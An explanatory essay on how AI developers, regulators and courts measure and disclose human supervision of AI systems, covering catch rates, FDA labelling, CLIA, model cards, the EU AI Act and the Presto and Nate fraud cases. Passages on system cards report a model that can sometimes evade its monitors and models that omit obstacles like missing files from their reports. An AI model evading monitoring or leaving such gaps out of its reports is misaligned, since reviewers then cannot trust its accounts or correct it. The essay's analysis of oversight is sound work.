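Anthropic interprets its own figures more favourably. It argues that experienced users now supervise differently, letting the agent work, watching what it does and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. There is a good case for Anthropic's interpretation. Users have limited attention, and reviewing a hundred routine commands leaves less for the few decisions that matter. If prompt-by-prompt approval catches about one dangerous command in seven, users who give it up may not lose much.

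The best evidence that people don't click through everything an AI agent asks them to approve is how often they reject its plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Rejecting a bad plan can also prevent dozens of bad actions at once. Some users may reject a plan because they changed their minds, but people who reject two plans in five are probably reading them.

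Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They point to experienced developers who trust an agent to follow its plan and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Reading a plan carefully helps less if the agent then departs from it, and the silent defects in the October experiment passed every supplied check. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of AI erodes the skills needed for oversight. If so, a person with 750 sessions may have become better at directing the agent and worse at reading its code. The October experiment gives this view some support, because participants with more Python skill were better at detecting defects, while those with more experience of agents were not. But it had only 36 participants, and it tested how well they reviewed finished code, not how well they judged when to interrupt an agent.

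Anthropic's comparison between new and experienced users can't establish whether experience changes how people supervise the tool, because those who reach 750 sessions liked it enough to keep using it and may have supervised it differently from the start.

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that replacing manual approval with a classifier, as auto mode does, need not make outcomes worse. It does not show that experienced users supervise well, because the study compared modes rather than users, and users had chosen their own modes.

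To tell whether experienced users direct their attention better or are just less attentive, researchers would have to measure how often users catch errors at different levels of experience. They could follow the same people from their first session to their hundredth, giving them tasks of similar difficulty with planted errors. Or independent reviewers could examine a random sample of real turns, including uninterrupted ones, and record which contained a serious error. If experienced users direct their attention better, more of their interruptions will fall on faulty turns, and fewer serious errors will remain in the turns they let run. More errors will remain if they are less attentive, regardless of the interruption rate.

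Suppose two users each supervise 100 agent turns, 12 of which contain a serious error, and each user interrupts nine turns. One user stops eight of the faulty turns and the other stops three. Both have an interruption rate of 9%, but their catch rates are 67% and 25%.

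## Stating the skill an operator needs: medical device labelling

In the October 2026 experiment with a coding agent, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners, so a catch rate means little without a description of the people who achieved it. Medical device regulators have long asked for such descriptions. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new device usually has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who will use it, where, and with what training. It then has to show that the device works when those people use it.

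### Intended use

A device's intended use is the purpose for which the company offers it, judged mainly by the company's claims in labels, manuals and advertising. The FDA authorises a device only for that use. Suppose a program that marks suspicious spots on scans is authorised as an aid for radiologists. The company can't sell it to family doctors as a substitute for a radiologist, because the evidence came from radiologists, who could recognise a bad suggestion.

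Labelling, which includes both the label and the manual, passes these conditions on to buyers. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for companies, restates the basic rule that the directions must be good enough for a layperson to use the device safely or, for a prescription device, for a practitioner licensed to use it. Every device's labelling therefore already indicates, at least roughly, what skill the operator needs.

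### What the draft guidance asks for

The draft recommends much more detail for devices that contain AI. Some of it goes to FDA in the company's application, and some goes to users in the labelling.

| Subject | Told to FDA | Told to users |
|---|---|---|
| People | Qualifications and training of everyone who installs, runs, maintains or interprets the device | Skills and training of those who prepare its input data |
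| Automation | How much the device automates compared with current care | How much it is meant to automate |
| Output | How clinicians will use it in their workflow | What it means and how to use it |
| Performance | Full study plans and results | Accuracy figures with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups |
| Limitations | The model's biases and limitations | All known limitations |

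The comparison with current care comes close to describing supervision. For instance, it would tell FDA whether one doctor will now read each scan instead of two. But the draft asks for this comparison in the application, and asks only for the "intended degree of automation" in the labelling. A hospital could therefore learn less than the regulator about the work the device leaves to its staff.

The advice on limitations could help reviewers directly. In FDA's example, the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. This might not justify a formal warning, but a doctor would benefit from knowing it when the device suggests that diagnosis, because she could then focus her checking on the outputs most likely to be wrong.

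The FDA also suggests that companies analyse their results by the user's skill, where relevant. A company that did so could give evidence of the skill needed instead of a job title. For example, it could show that the device works as well for general nurses as for specialist nurses.

The draft includes an example model card to organise this information for users and healthcare providers. The card covers the device's intended use, its intended users and the evidence of its safety and effectiveness. FDA does not require companies to use a model card, and Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, describe it as a suggested new element of labelling.

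### Still a draft

FDA has not finalised the guidance. The comment period ended in April 2025, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's second-priority list. MedTech Dive (2026) reported in April that Michelle Tarver, who directs FDA's device centre, still planned to issue it and that staff were reviewing the comments. On 1 October 2026, the agency moved the guidance to its top-priority list for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

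The recommendations therefore have not changed since FDA wrote them in January 2025. Even a final version would not be binding, since companies may use another approach if it satisfies the law. At the start of 2026, though, FDA revised two other guidance documents and exempted some wellness features and some clinical decision support tools from device regulation, MedTech Dive reported. Operators of an exempt tool get no FDA-reviewed label, even if its output needs a lot of checking.

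### Usability studies

A company can test a claim that nurses can operate its device safely, usually through a usability study at the end of development. People who resemble the intended users receive the training that real users would get, then work with the finished device in realistic conditions. Researchers watch how they handle the critical tasks, those where a mistake could cause serious harm.

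With AI, the critical task is often a judgement. A nurse may open an alert about sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) without trouble and still misunderstand it. Henry and Forton write that the company should check whether clinicians understand what triggered such an alert, how confident the AI is, and when to question or override the output. They add that companies will have to consider over-reliance and automation bias, and might require users to check the AI's work when its confidence falls below a threshold. Chatrath and colleagues tested this arrangement on clinical audits.

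These studies are good at finding confusing designs but poor at measuring how often people make mistakes. FDA's 2016 general guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants for each distinct group of users. If one user in ten would make a certain mistake, a study with 15 people has a 79% chance of observing it at least once. But if none of the 15 makes the mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. A company whose device passed such a test could reasonably claim that nurses understand the alert, but not that they would catch 95% of false alerts, especially at the end of a night shift.

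### Reader studies

When an AI system helps doctors interpret medical images, the FDA usually relies on a reader study. Doctors of the same kind read cases with and without the AI's help, and experts or later test results establish the right answers. The study measures the performance of what the draft calls the human-device team, while a standalone test measures only the software's. A device can do well in a standalone test without improving the team's performance, for instance if it finds only tumours that doctors would have found anyway.

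In device regulation, reader studies come closest to testing supervision, because the doctor can reject the AI's suggestions. But their main result is usually the combined accuracy of doctor and AI, and doctors who supervise the AI very differently can reach the same accuracy. Suppose two groups of doctors each read 200 scans with an AI system that gets 180 right and 20 wrong.

| | Group X | Group Y |
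|---|---|---|
| Doctor right when the AI is right | 175 of 180 | 166 of 180 |
| Doctor right when the AI is wrong | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Catch rate | 25% | 70% |
| Team accuracy if the AI's errors double | 83% | 88% |

Group X mostly accepts the AI's suggestions, while group Y disputes them, sometimes wrongly. A label that gave only the team's accuracy would describe both groups the same way. The last row matters because AI performance can deteriorate after a device goes on sale. The FDA warns that patients and equipment change, and that users may be less likely to notice a decline when a process is highly automated. Group X depends much more than group Y on the AI continuing to perform as well as it did in the study.

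A company could publish the catch rate without running a new study, since it already knows which suggestions were wrong. The mammogram study that the EDPS summarised examined the readings with wrong suggestions separately. The draft's list of labelling contents does not specifically include this breakdown.

Reader studies usually include a much higher share of scans showing disease than an ordinary clinic sees, because a realistic mix would require thousands of scans. Readers probably also perform better in these studies than they would in practice, since attention fades when there is little to find.

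### IDx-DR and the novice operator

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. It was the first AI device authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The case shows how a company can prove that operators need very little skill.

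The authorisation covers use by healthcare providers with one model of camera, for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The operator photographs both eyes. The software checks the quality of the pictures and prompts the operator to retake them if they are too poor. It then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should return in 12 months.

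The trial, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues reported in 2018, enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The operators were staff at those sites who had never photographed an eye. They got a single four-hour training session and no more during the study. Certified photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the AI's results. The independent grading was important because Abràmoff had founded the company that made the device.

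Of 852 participants whom the reading centre could grade, the novices obtained a usable AI result for 819, or 96%. These were the outcomes:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| AI refers the patient | 173 | 65 |
| AI tells the patient to return in a year | 25 | 556 |

The system therefore detected 87.4% of the patients with disease and cleared 89.5% of those without it. (The published paper gives 87.2% and 90.7% after a statistical adjustment.) Both results exceeded the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

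These figures include the effects of the operators' mistakes. If the novices had taken pictures that caused the software to make errors, its accuracy would have been lower, and if they had failed to get usable pictures, the 96% would have been lower. Testing the software on photographs taken by professionals would not have revealed either problem. The trial is therefore evidence that a clinic worker with no experience and four hours' training can run this device at this accuracy.

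The stated skill covers only taking the pictures. Nobody at the clinic checks the diagnosis, and the operators wouldn't be able to. The 25 patients the AI wrongly cleared would leave with the wrong result, and their main protection would be the next year's examination. In the terms used for AI agents, the system has a review share of zero for the patients it clears.

The skilled work comes after the AI gives its result. The AI referred 238 of the 819 patients (29%), and 65 of these referrals were false alarms. An eye specialist has to see all 238 referred patients, as well as those without a usable result. A clinic that planned its staffing only from the four-hour training session would overlook this work, although anyone can calculate the amount from the trial's figures.

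When FDA authorised IDx-DR, it set binding conditions for later devices of the same type. A company must provide a training programme and test how it affects users' performance. The labelling must explain how user interaction and training affect the device's performance. This requirement is stronger than anything in the 2025 draft, and FDA could write it because the device does one job for one kind of operator.

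### Laboratory tests scored by the skill they demand

Another American scheme goes further and puts numbers on skill. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, usually called CLIA, the difficulty of a laboratory test determines who may perform it. FDA scores each commercial test from 1 to 3 on seven criteria. Four of them resemble the demands of supervising an AI system:

| Criterion | Score of 1 | Score of 3 |
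|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Minimal, and staff can learn it on the job | Specialised scientific knowledge is essential |
| Training and experience | Minimal training, limited experience | Specialised training, perhaps substantial experience |
| Troubleshooting and maintenance | Automatic, or needs little judgement | Needs decisions and direct intervention |
| Interpretation and judgement | Minimal | Extensive and independent |

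The other three concern preparing materials, carrying out the steps, and the materials used for calibration and quality checks. A total of 12 or less makes a test moderately complex, and a higher total makes it highly complex. Staff who perform moderately complex tests generally need at least a secondary school diploma and documented training, while those who perform highly complex tests generally need college-level education in laboratory science or the equivalent.

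Adding the scores together can hide very demanding requirements. A test could score 3 for both knowledge and judgement and still count as moderately complex, because scores of 1 on the other five criteria would bring its total to only 11. A score for AI supervision that added up separate demands would have the same problem, because an agent that is easy to install and rarely interrupts its user may still need an expert to recognise its errors.

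The simplest tests can get a waiver, which lets places such as pharmacies and doctors' offices run them without staff who have the qualifications the law otherwise requires. To get one, a company generally has to show that untrained people can run the test accurately. FDA's guidance on waiver applications recommends a study with about 360 samples and at least nine operators in all, at three or more sites like those where the test will be used. The operators get the instructions that come with the test but no coaching. Researchers compare the operators' results with the results trained staff get using an established method.

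The guidance also recommends stress tests in which researchers deliberately make mistakes a careless user might make, such as adding too little blood or leaving the test in a hot room. The device should still give the right result or give none. These tests cover mistakes that an ordinary user study can miss, since nine people are unlikely to make every mistake that thousands of later users will make.

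The company can draw a much firmer conclusion about results from the 360 samples than it can about mistakes in use from 15 participants. If none of the 360 results is dangerously wrong, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 0.8%, as long as the samples and operators are typical.

The developer of program B, the dose-copying software in the invented hospital, could run the same kind of study to show that a new clerk can correct the letters the program marks as doubtful. Nine clerks at three hospitals could work through 360 marked letters using only the manual, and pharmacists could check the same letters separately. If the clerks' corrections were as good as the pharmacists', the study would justify writing "clerk" on the label. The developer could write "pharmacist" instead if it didn't want to pay for the study.

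Under CLIA, a new test counts as highly complex until FDA has categorised it, so anyone who claims that it is easy to perform has to prove it. AI developers currently face no such default outside regulated fields, so they can advertise an agent as suitable for beginners without showing that beginners notice its errors.

Waived tests also illustrate how supervision in practice commonly falls short of what is needed. The waiver studies had established what an untrained person could do when following the manufacturer's instructions. But federal surveys of waived laboratories between 2002 and 2004 found that about a fifth did not carry out quality checks as those instructions required.

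### What the label leaves out

Labels are much better at stating who may operate a device than how much work the operator will have. A label that named only the operator would describe the invented hospital's programs A and D identically, although program A takes 30 times as many hours of checking. Buyers of real devices lack the same information. The draft's list of labelling contents doesn't include the time an operator needs to check an output or the number of outputs an operator can safely check in an hour.

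FDA leaves this out because its role is to judge whether devices are safe and effective, and staffing costs are a matter for the buyer. In practice, safety and effectiveness are hard to separate from staffing. If doctors in a reader study took four minutes per scan, the study is weak evidence of how well the device would work in a hospital that allows them two. If the label included the pace of work in the study, a hospital could at least see when it was going outside the tested conditions.

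The draft does list changes in users' behaviour, and in who the users are, among the possible causes of declining performance that a monitoring plan could track after a device goes on sale. But FDA generally does not require such a plan for the common type of application in which a company shows that its device is equivalent to an existing one.

Another limit is that the label mainly restricts what the company may claim. US law leaves doctors free to use an authorised device off-label, for purposes its label doesn't mention, since FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. A doctor could use IDx-DR on a patient who already has a diagnosis of retinopathy, and neither of them could learn from the trial how accurate the result was.

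CLIA is again stricter and requires more skill from laboratories that depart from the label. If a laboratory changes the procedure in the instructions for a waived test, the waiver no longer applies and the test counts as highly complex. The laboratory may then run it only with qualified staff and after establishing for itself that the test works. Enforcement is harder, because waived laboratories do not get routine inspections.

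### General-purpose AI and named uses

Medical device labelling relies on each device having an intended use, but a general-purpose model may both summarise contracts and check prescriptions. No single kind of operator is right for both tasks, and the model's developer may make no medical claim.

In August 2026, FDA requested comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. It would sort device functions by the consequences of a wrong output and by what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the second scale as running from giving information, to directing a clinician's actions, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The scale therefore treats supervision as a reason to consider a function less risky. That is sound only if the supervisor would notice a wrong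 action in time, so it would be natural to ask for a catch rate for supervised functions.

The paper also links risk to the user's skill. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that functions for patients may need tighter controls than functions for clinicians, because people with little expertise are worse at recognising errors. The same model giving the same answers could therefore be acceptable for clinicians but not for patients.

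Under this approach, the company that makes the finished medical product would evaluate it for its intended use. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that FDA would not ask the company to evaluate the underlying model separately. The model's developer could voluntarily file information about it with FDA, perhaps as a model card, and let device companies refer to the file. This would help the regulator, but not a hospital whose staff use an ordinary chatbot to check doses. Covington also points out that formal guidance may be years away, since FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later.

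Developers could respond by labelling particular uses rather than the whole model. The FDA already categorises each test that a laboratory instrument performs, so one machine can fall into several categories. Some small blood analysers have a waiver for whole blood but count as moderately complex for serum or plasma, which someone first has to separate from the blood cells.

A label for one use of a general-purpose model, such as the clinical audits that Chatrath and colleagues studied, could state the share of the model's work that people must review to meet a given reliability target, and the lowest success rate those reviewers need. For Claude Sonnet 5, that minimum was 67.7%. A minimum success rate describes the required skill more usefully than "clinician", because nurses or trainees whom that job title would exclude might meet it.

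If developers chose which uses to label, they could label a few easy tasks and omit the dangerous ones, or those their customers attempt most often. Regulators or large buyers could instead name the uses, starting with common tasks where an unnoticed error does serious harm. They could also borrow CLIA's default and assume that, for any unlabelled use, an expert has to check every output until somebody shows otherwise. That default would be far too strict for drafting a birthday message, but it is roughly what a careful hospital would do anyway if an AI system were copying drug doses into patients' records.

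## What developers already publish and what the law already requires

Outside regulated fields such as medicine, AI developers mostly decide what to publish about supervising their systems. Many use some version of the model card, a format the FDA also adapted for its draft guidance. The European Union has adopted stricter rules for some uses of AI, and U.S. laws against deception limit what a company can claim about how little human help its product needs.

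### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each machine-learning model they release. Some serious errors had come to light only after the people affected complained. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later research showed that such systems erred disproportionately often on darker-skinned women. An average score can hide such a gap, so the paper's main proposal is that developers report results separately for different groups and conditions.

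The proposed card has nine sections. None is for supervision, but most have room for part of it:

| Section | What it covers | Supervision details that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type | None |
| Intended use | Uses, users, unsuitable uses | Who should review the output |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that affect results | Operator skill, time allowed per check |
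| Metrics | Performance measures and thresholds | Review share, catch rate |
| Evaluation data | Test data and why the developer chose it | Who reviewed the test cases |
| Training data | Data the model learned from | None |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor | Catch rates at each skill level |
| Ethical considerations | Risks and safeguards | Human review as a safeguard |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | Conditions in which nobody tested the reviewers |

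A buyer would not currently learn much about skill from the entry for intended users, because it distinguishes groups such as hobbyists and businesses rather than people with different qualifications.

One of the two example cards calls for human supervision without saying how much. It covers a program that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The card recommends the program for supporting human moderators and rules out "fully automated moderation". Suppose a forum with 10,000 comments a day follows this advice. A strict threshold might flag 200 comments, which a moderator could read in 50 minutes at 15 seconds each, while a looser one might flag 1,000, which would take over four hours. Both arrangements follow the card's advice. The card's main performance figure doesn't help the forum choose between them, because it measures how well the scores separate toxic comments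 from harmless ones across all thresholds.

Mitchell and colleagues suggested giving digital model cards a slider, so that readers could change the threshold and see how the results changed. If the slider also showed how many comments the program would flag and how many toxic ones it would miss, a forum could use it to plan its moderators' hours. The result would resemble the risk–coverage curve that researchers now use for AI agents.

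"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a model card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and that the format is unlikely to be standardised enough in the near future to prevent misleading results. It therefore recommends using cards alongside other checks, such as outside audits.

### System cards from OpenAI and Anthropic

A model card describes a model, but the work of supervising an agent also depends on the agent's tools, interface and safeguards. Leading AI companies now publish system cards, which are much longer and also cover some of these.

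OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is more than 70 pages long. It opens with the seven most important points about the safety of the launch, which cover the model's hacking ability, its resistance to manipulation, its behaviour in tests and the monitoring around it. None of the seven includes an intervention rate, a review share or a description of the skill a user needs, nor do the headings of the first nine sections include any of these. Those headings name subjects such as health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability (how easily others can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions).

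The card does describe human supervision inside the company. When OpenAI's own staff use Astra with tools, an automated monitor watches for misaligned behaviour and pages people, who can stop the work. OpenAI does not report in that passage how often the monitor pages someone, how long people take to respond or how many alerts are false. OpenAI has extended similar monitoring to all customers' use of Astra with tools, and mentions that this takes significant computing resources but not how much staff time it takes.

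The card reports one result that looks like a measure of supervision: in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That would probably mean less work for whoever investigates the flags, but the number of flags, like a count of interventions, depends on the monitor's catch rate as well as on the number of lapses. If the catch rate had fallen from 80% to 50%, the flags would have halved even if serious lapses had fallen only from 100 to 80.

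The monitor's catch rate could well be lower for Astra, because OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and can sometimes evade its monitors. OpenAI found this mainly in tests where it told Astra to evade them. Its other tests indicate that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often, so the fall in flags is probably at least partly a real improvement. Readers would need the monitor's catch rate on the same tasks to convert that fall into a figure for supervision.

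A week after publication, OpenAI added a caution that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. The caution is sensible, but a customer deciding how much of the model's work to check needs to know how reliable the model is in their own setting.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section called "Blocker Deception". In its release announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, but that added instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced the problem. These results are useful to reviewers, who may rely on the agent's report to decide what to check. An agent that doesn't mention the missing file is more like the invented hospital's program A than program B, because nothing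 marks the doubtful work. Someone would still have to test how often reviewers notice the omissions, and how long it takes them, to convert the omission rate into hours of checking.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards against misuse. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Customers can't tell from this difference how much checking either version needs in ordinary work. Anthropic published its most useful figures on supervision, including how often users interrupt Claude Code and how often testers refused a dangerous command, in separate posts about that product.

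### What the AI Agent Index counted

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. They recorded 45 items of information on each agent, including whether it asks for approval, whether users can monitor it and how they can stop it. They did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

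| Control documented | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Command-line agent that requires confirmation for sensitive operations | 3 |
| Browser agent that asks only before high-risk steps, such as payments | 4 |
| "Watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
| Detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of reasoning, without a detailed record | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hits a limit | 12 |
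| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |

These counts cover what a person can do to supervise an agent but don't measure how much the person has to do. For example, an agent with a stop button may need to be stopped every ten minutes or once a year.

They do help readers interpret an intervention rate, though. Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, which both operate web browsers, gave users little or no way to step in once a task had started. Their intervention rates during a task would be close to zero however many mistakes they made. A supervision statement should therefore list the ways a person could have intervened and report how often people did.

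The index also shows why a developer may not know how much supervision its product gets. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers build their own agents. Actions require approval by default, but customers can create agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, and run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which can fully see the other's contribution. HubSpot could publish how its templates perform in tests, but only the customer knows whether anyone reads the output.

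Information about safety was scarcer than information about features. Eight of the 45 items for each agent covered safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The share of empty entries was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight items, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information on one. Nine developers reported results on capability benchmarks, but only four agents had their own system cards, separate from those for the underlying models.

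Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be needed. The EU's AI Act contains the most developed set of such requirements.

### What the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include parts of products that product-safety law already covers and stand-alone systems used in sensitive fields such as hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. Three of its articles divide the work of human oversight between the developer, which the Act calls the provider, and the deployer.

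Article 14 covers design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its context. The people in charge have to be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
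- stop the system safely

This list covers most of what an operator needs to be able to do, but the Act does not specify how many errors an overseer has to catch for oversight to count as effective. The duty on automation bias is also limited, because telling people about the bias does not prevent it.

Article 14 sets one number, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Legislators chose that number as a safeguard, but nobody has to measure how many false matches two people catch. The second person may be less careful because the first has already agreed.

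Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use. These must include the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, foreseeable risks, help with interpreting the output, and the oversight measures from Article 14. They must also list the computing and hardware resources the system needs, along with any maintenance and how often it is needed.

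The instructions therefore have to include some figures, but the law doesn't require any for supervision. A provider has to state the system's accuracy, the hardware it runs on and how often it needs maintenance. The provider also has to describe the human oversight, but not how often people will need to intervene or how many hours of checking to plan for. The drafters evidently thought it reasonable to make providers state operating requirements in advance, and they could have added staff time to the same list.

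Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and does not limit how many cases one person may oversee.

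Suppose an employer uses a program that rejects 1,600 job applications a month. The provider writes in its instructions that a trained recruiter should review every rejection and can reverse it. One employer gives recruiters 20 seconds per rejection, or about nine hours a month, and another gives them five minutes, or about 133 hours. Both could argue they had followed the instructions. A regulator could reply that recruiters with 20 seconds lack the "necessary support", and that argument might well succeed. The argument would be much easier to make if the provider had published how many wrong rejections recruiters caught at each pace.

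The provider has to assess what oversight is needed as part of the technical file it keeps for the authorities. The provider could include measurements, and a strict authority might expect them, but the public can't see the file. Under the Act as adopted, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems also have to upload the instructions for use to an EU database that anyone can search, except for systems used in policing and migration. If regulators or standards bodies decided that the instructions should contain a catch rate or a review share, providers could publish it in that database.

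These duties apply to particular uses, much like the FDA's rules on intended use. A general-purpose coding agent is not high-risk merely because it could do serious damage. Most of the work people now give to agents, such as writing software or summarising reports, probably falls outside all three articles.

### When the European duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

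As of December 2026, providers do not yet have to supply the instructions that Article 13 describes, and deployers do not yet have to staff oversight as Article 26 requires. The amendments also clarified the scope of a grace period for systems placed on the market before these duties apply. The delay gives standards bodies and regulators at least a year to decide what evidence of effective oversight they will accept, and they could ask for measurements without any change to the articles.

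### Presto's "non-intervention" rate

A company that publishes nothing about supervision can still break the law by making false claims about it. The clearest American example is *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, an order that the Securities and Exchange Commission issued on 14 January 2025.

Presto sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at restaurant drive-throughs. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that the product had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%.

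The SEC found that people were taking the orders. Presto introduced the first version of its own technology in September 2022. Software converted the customer's speech to text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India. The workers entered the order, and the system read a confirmation back to the customer. In June 2023, Presto began to test a more advanced version that could complete some orders without help, but workers still entered about 70% of all orders.

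Presto's rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. An order that a worker in the Philippines had typed in from start to finish counted as one without intervention, as long as nobody in the restaurant had to help. Presto disclosed the true position in stages after it learned of the SEC's investigation:

| Measure | Whose work counts | Orders with human help, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Presto's claim, January 2023 | Restaurant staff only, though Presto did not explain this | Fewer than 50 |
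| First version | Remote workers | 1,000 |
| Advanced version, from June 2023 | Remote workers | About 700 |
| Average for Presto's own technology, disclosed in December 2023 | Restaurant staff only | About 150 |

A restaurant manager planning staff shifts might reasonably want the last figure. An investor estimating Presto's costs would need the second and third, because Presto hired and trained the remote workers. Either figure could be reported honestly with a clear label. But "non-intervention" sounds as if it covers interventions by everyone, and Presto's executives knew it. In October 2022, one warned colleagues that the phrase "automation rate" implied there was no supervision, "which isn't true".

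Even a correction can contain a true but misleading figure. In November 2023, Presto disclosed that more than 70% of orders required a remote worker. A month later, it had to explain that this was the rate at the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that the rate at most locations was 100%.

The order also shows that the company selling a system may not know how much human work is behind it. Presto's largest customer used units that ran on another company's technology. Presto's executives understood that this supplier also used human workers to some extent, but the SEC found that they did not know in detail how much. They still reported the supplier's figures of 95% to 99% without verifying them. A deployer further down the supply chain would be even less able to find out.

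Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC ordered the company to stop violating the securities laws but did not fine it, after considering its poor finances, corrections and cooperation. By then, Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares.

### The charges against Nate's founder

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The app offered to complete a purchase on any shopping website with a single tap. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*), Saniger told investors that Nate could do this "without human intervention", except in unusual cases where the AI failed.

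Prosecutors allege that the real automation rate was effectively zero, that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand, and that the company later added simple bots for some transactions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the authorities also alleged that contractors in Romania were used. Saniger is said to have raised more than $40 million, partly because of his claims about AI.

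The SEC filed a civil case at the same time. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses Saniger of fraudulently soliciting investments from at least spring 2019 until December 2022. Unlike the Presto order, these documents contain only allegations. Saniger is presumed innocent unless prosecutors prove the criminal charges, each of which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison.

According to the indictment, Nate had an internal dashboard that displayed its automation rate. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret, and sometimes justified the secrecy by calling the rate a trade secret. If that is true, the company was already measuring the one number investors needed to learn that its central claim was false.

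### Half-truths and silence

Waymo also treats the rate at which its cars request human help as a trade secret. The legal position is different because Waymo acknowledges that remote workers advise its cars, has published how many are on duty, and has not claimed that the cars never need help.

The law that the SEC applied to Presto makes the same distinction. Someone selling securities may not obtain money by making an untrue statement about a material fact, or by leaving one out if the omission makes their other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under this provision, the SEC has to prove only negligence, not intent. A company that reports a 95% non-intervention rate therefore has to explain whose interventions it counted, but it doesn't have to report a rate at all unless its other statements would create a false impression without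 one or some other rule requires disclosure.

The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), holding that investors can sue under a related rule over half-truths but not over pure silence. A listed company may still have to discuss its use of human labour if that significantly affects its costs or risks. But there is no general requirement to calculate an intervention rate, and no standard unit for one.

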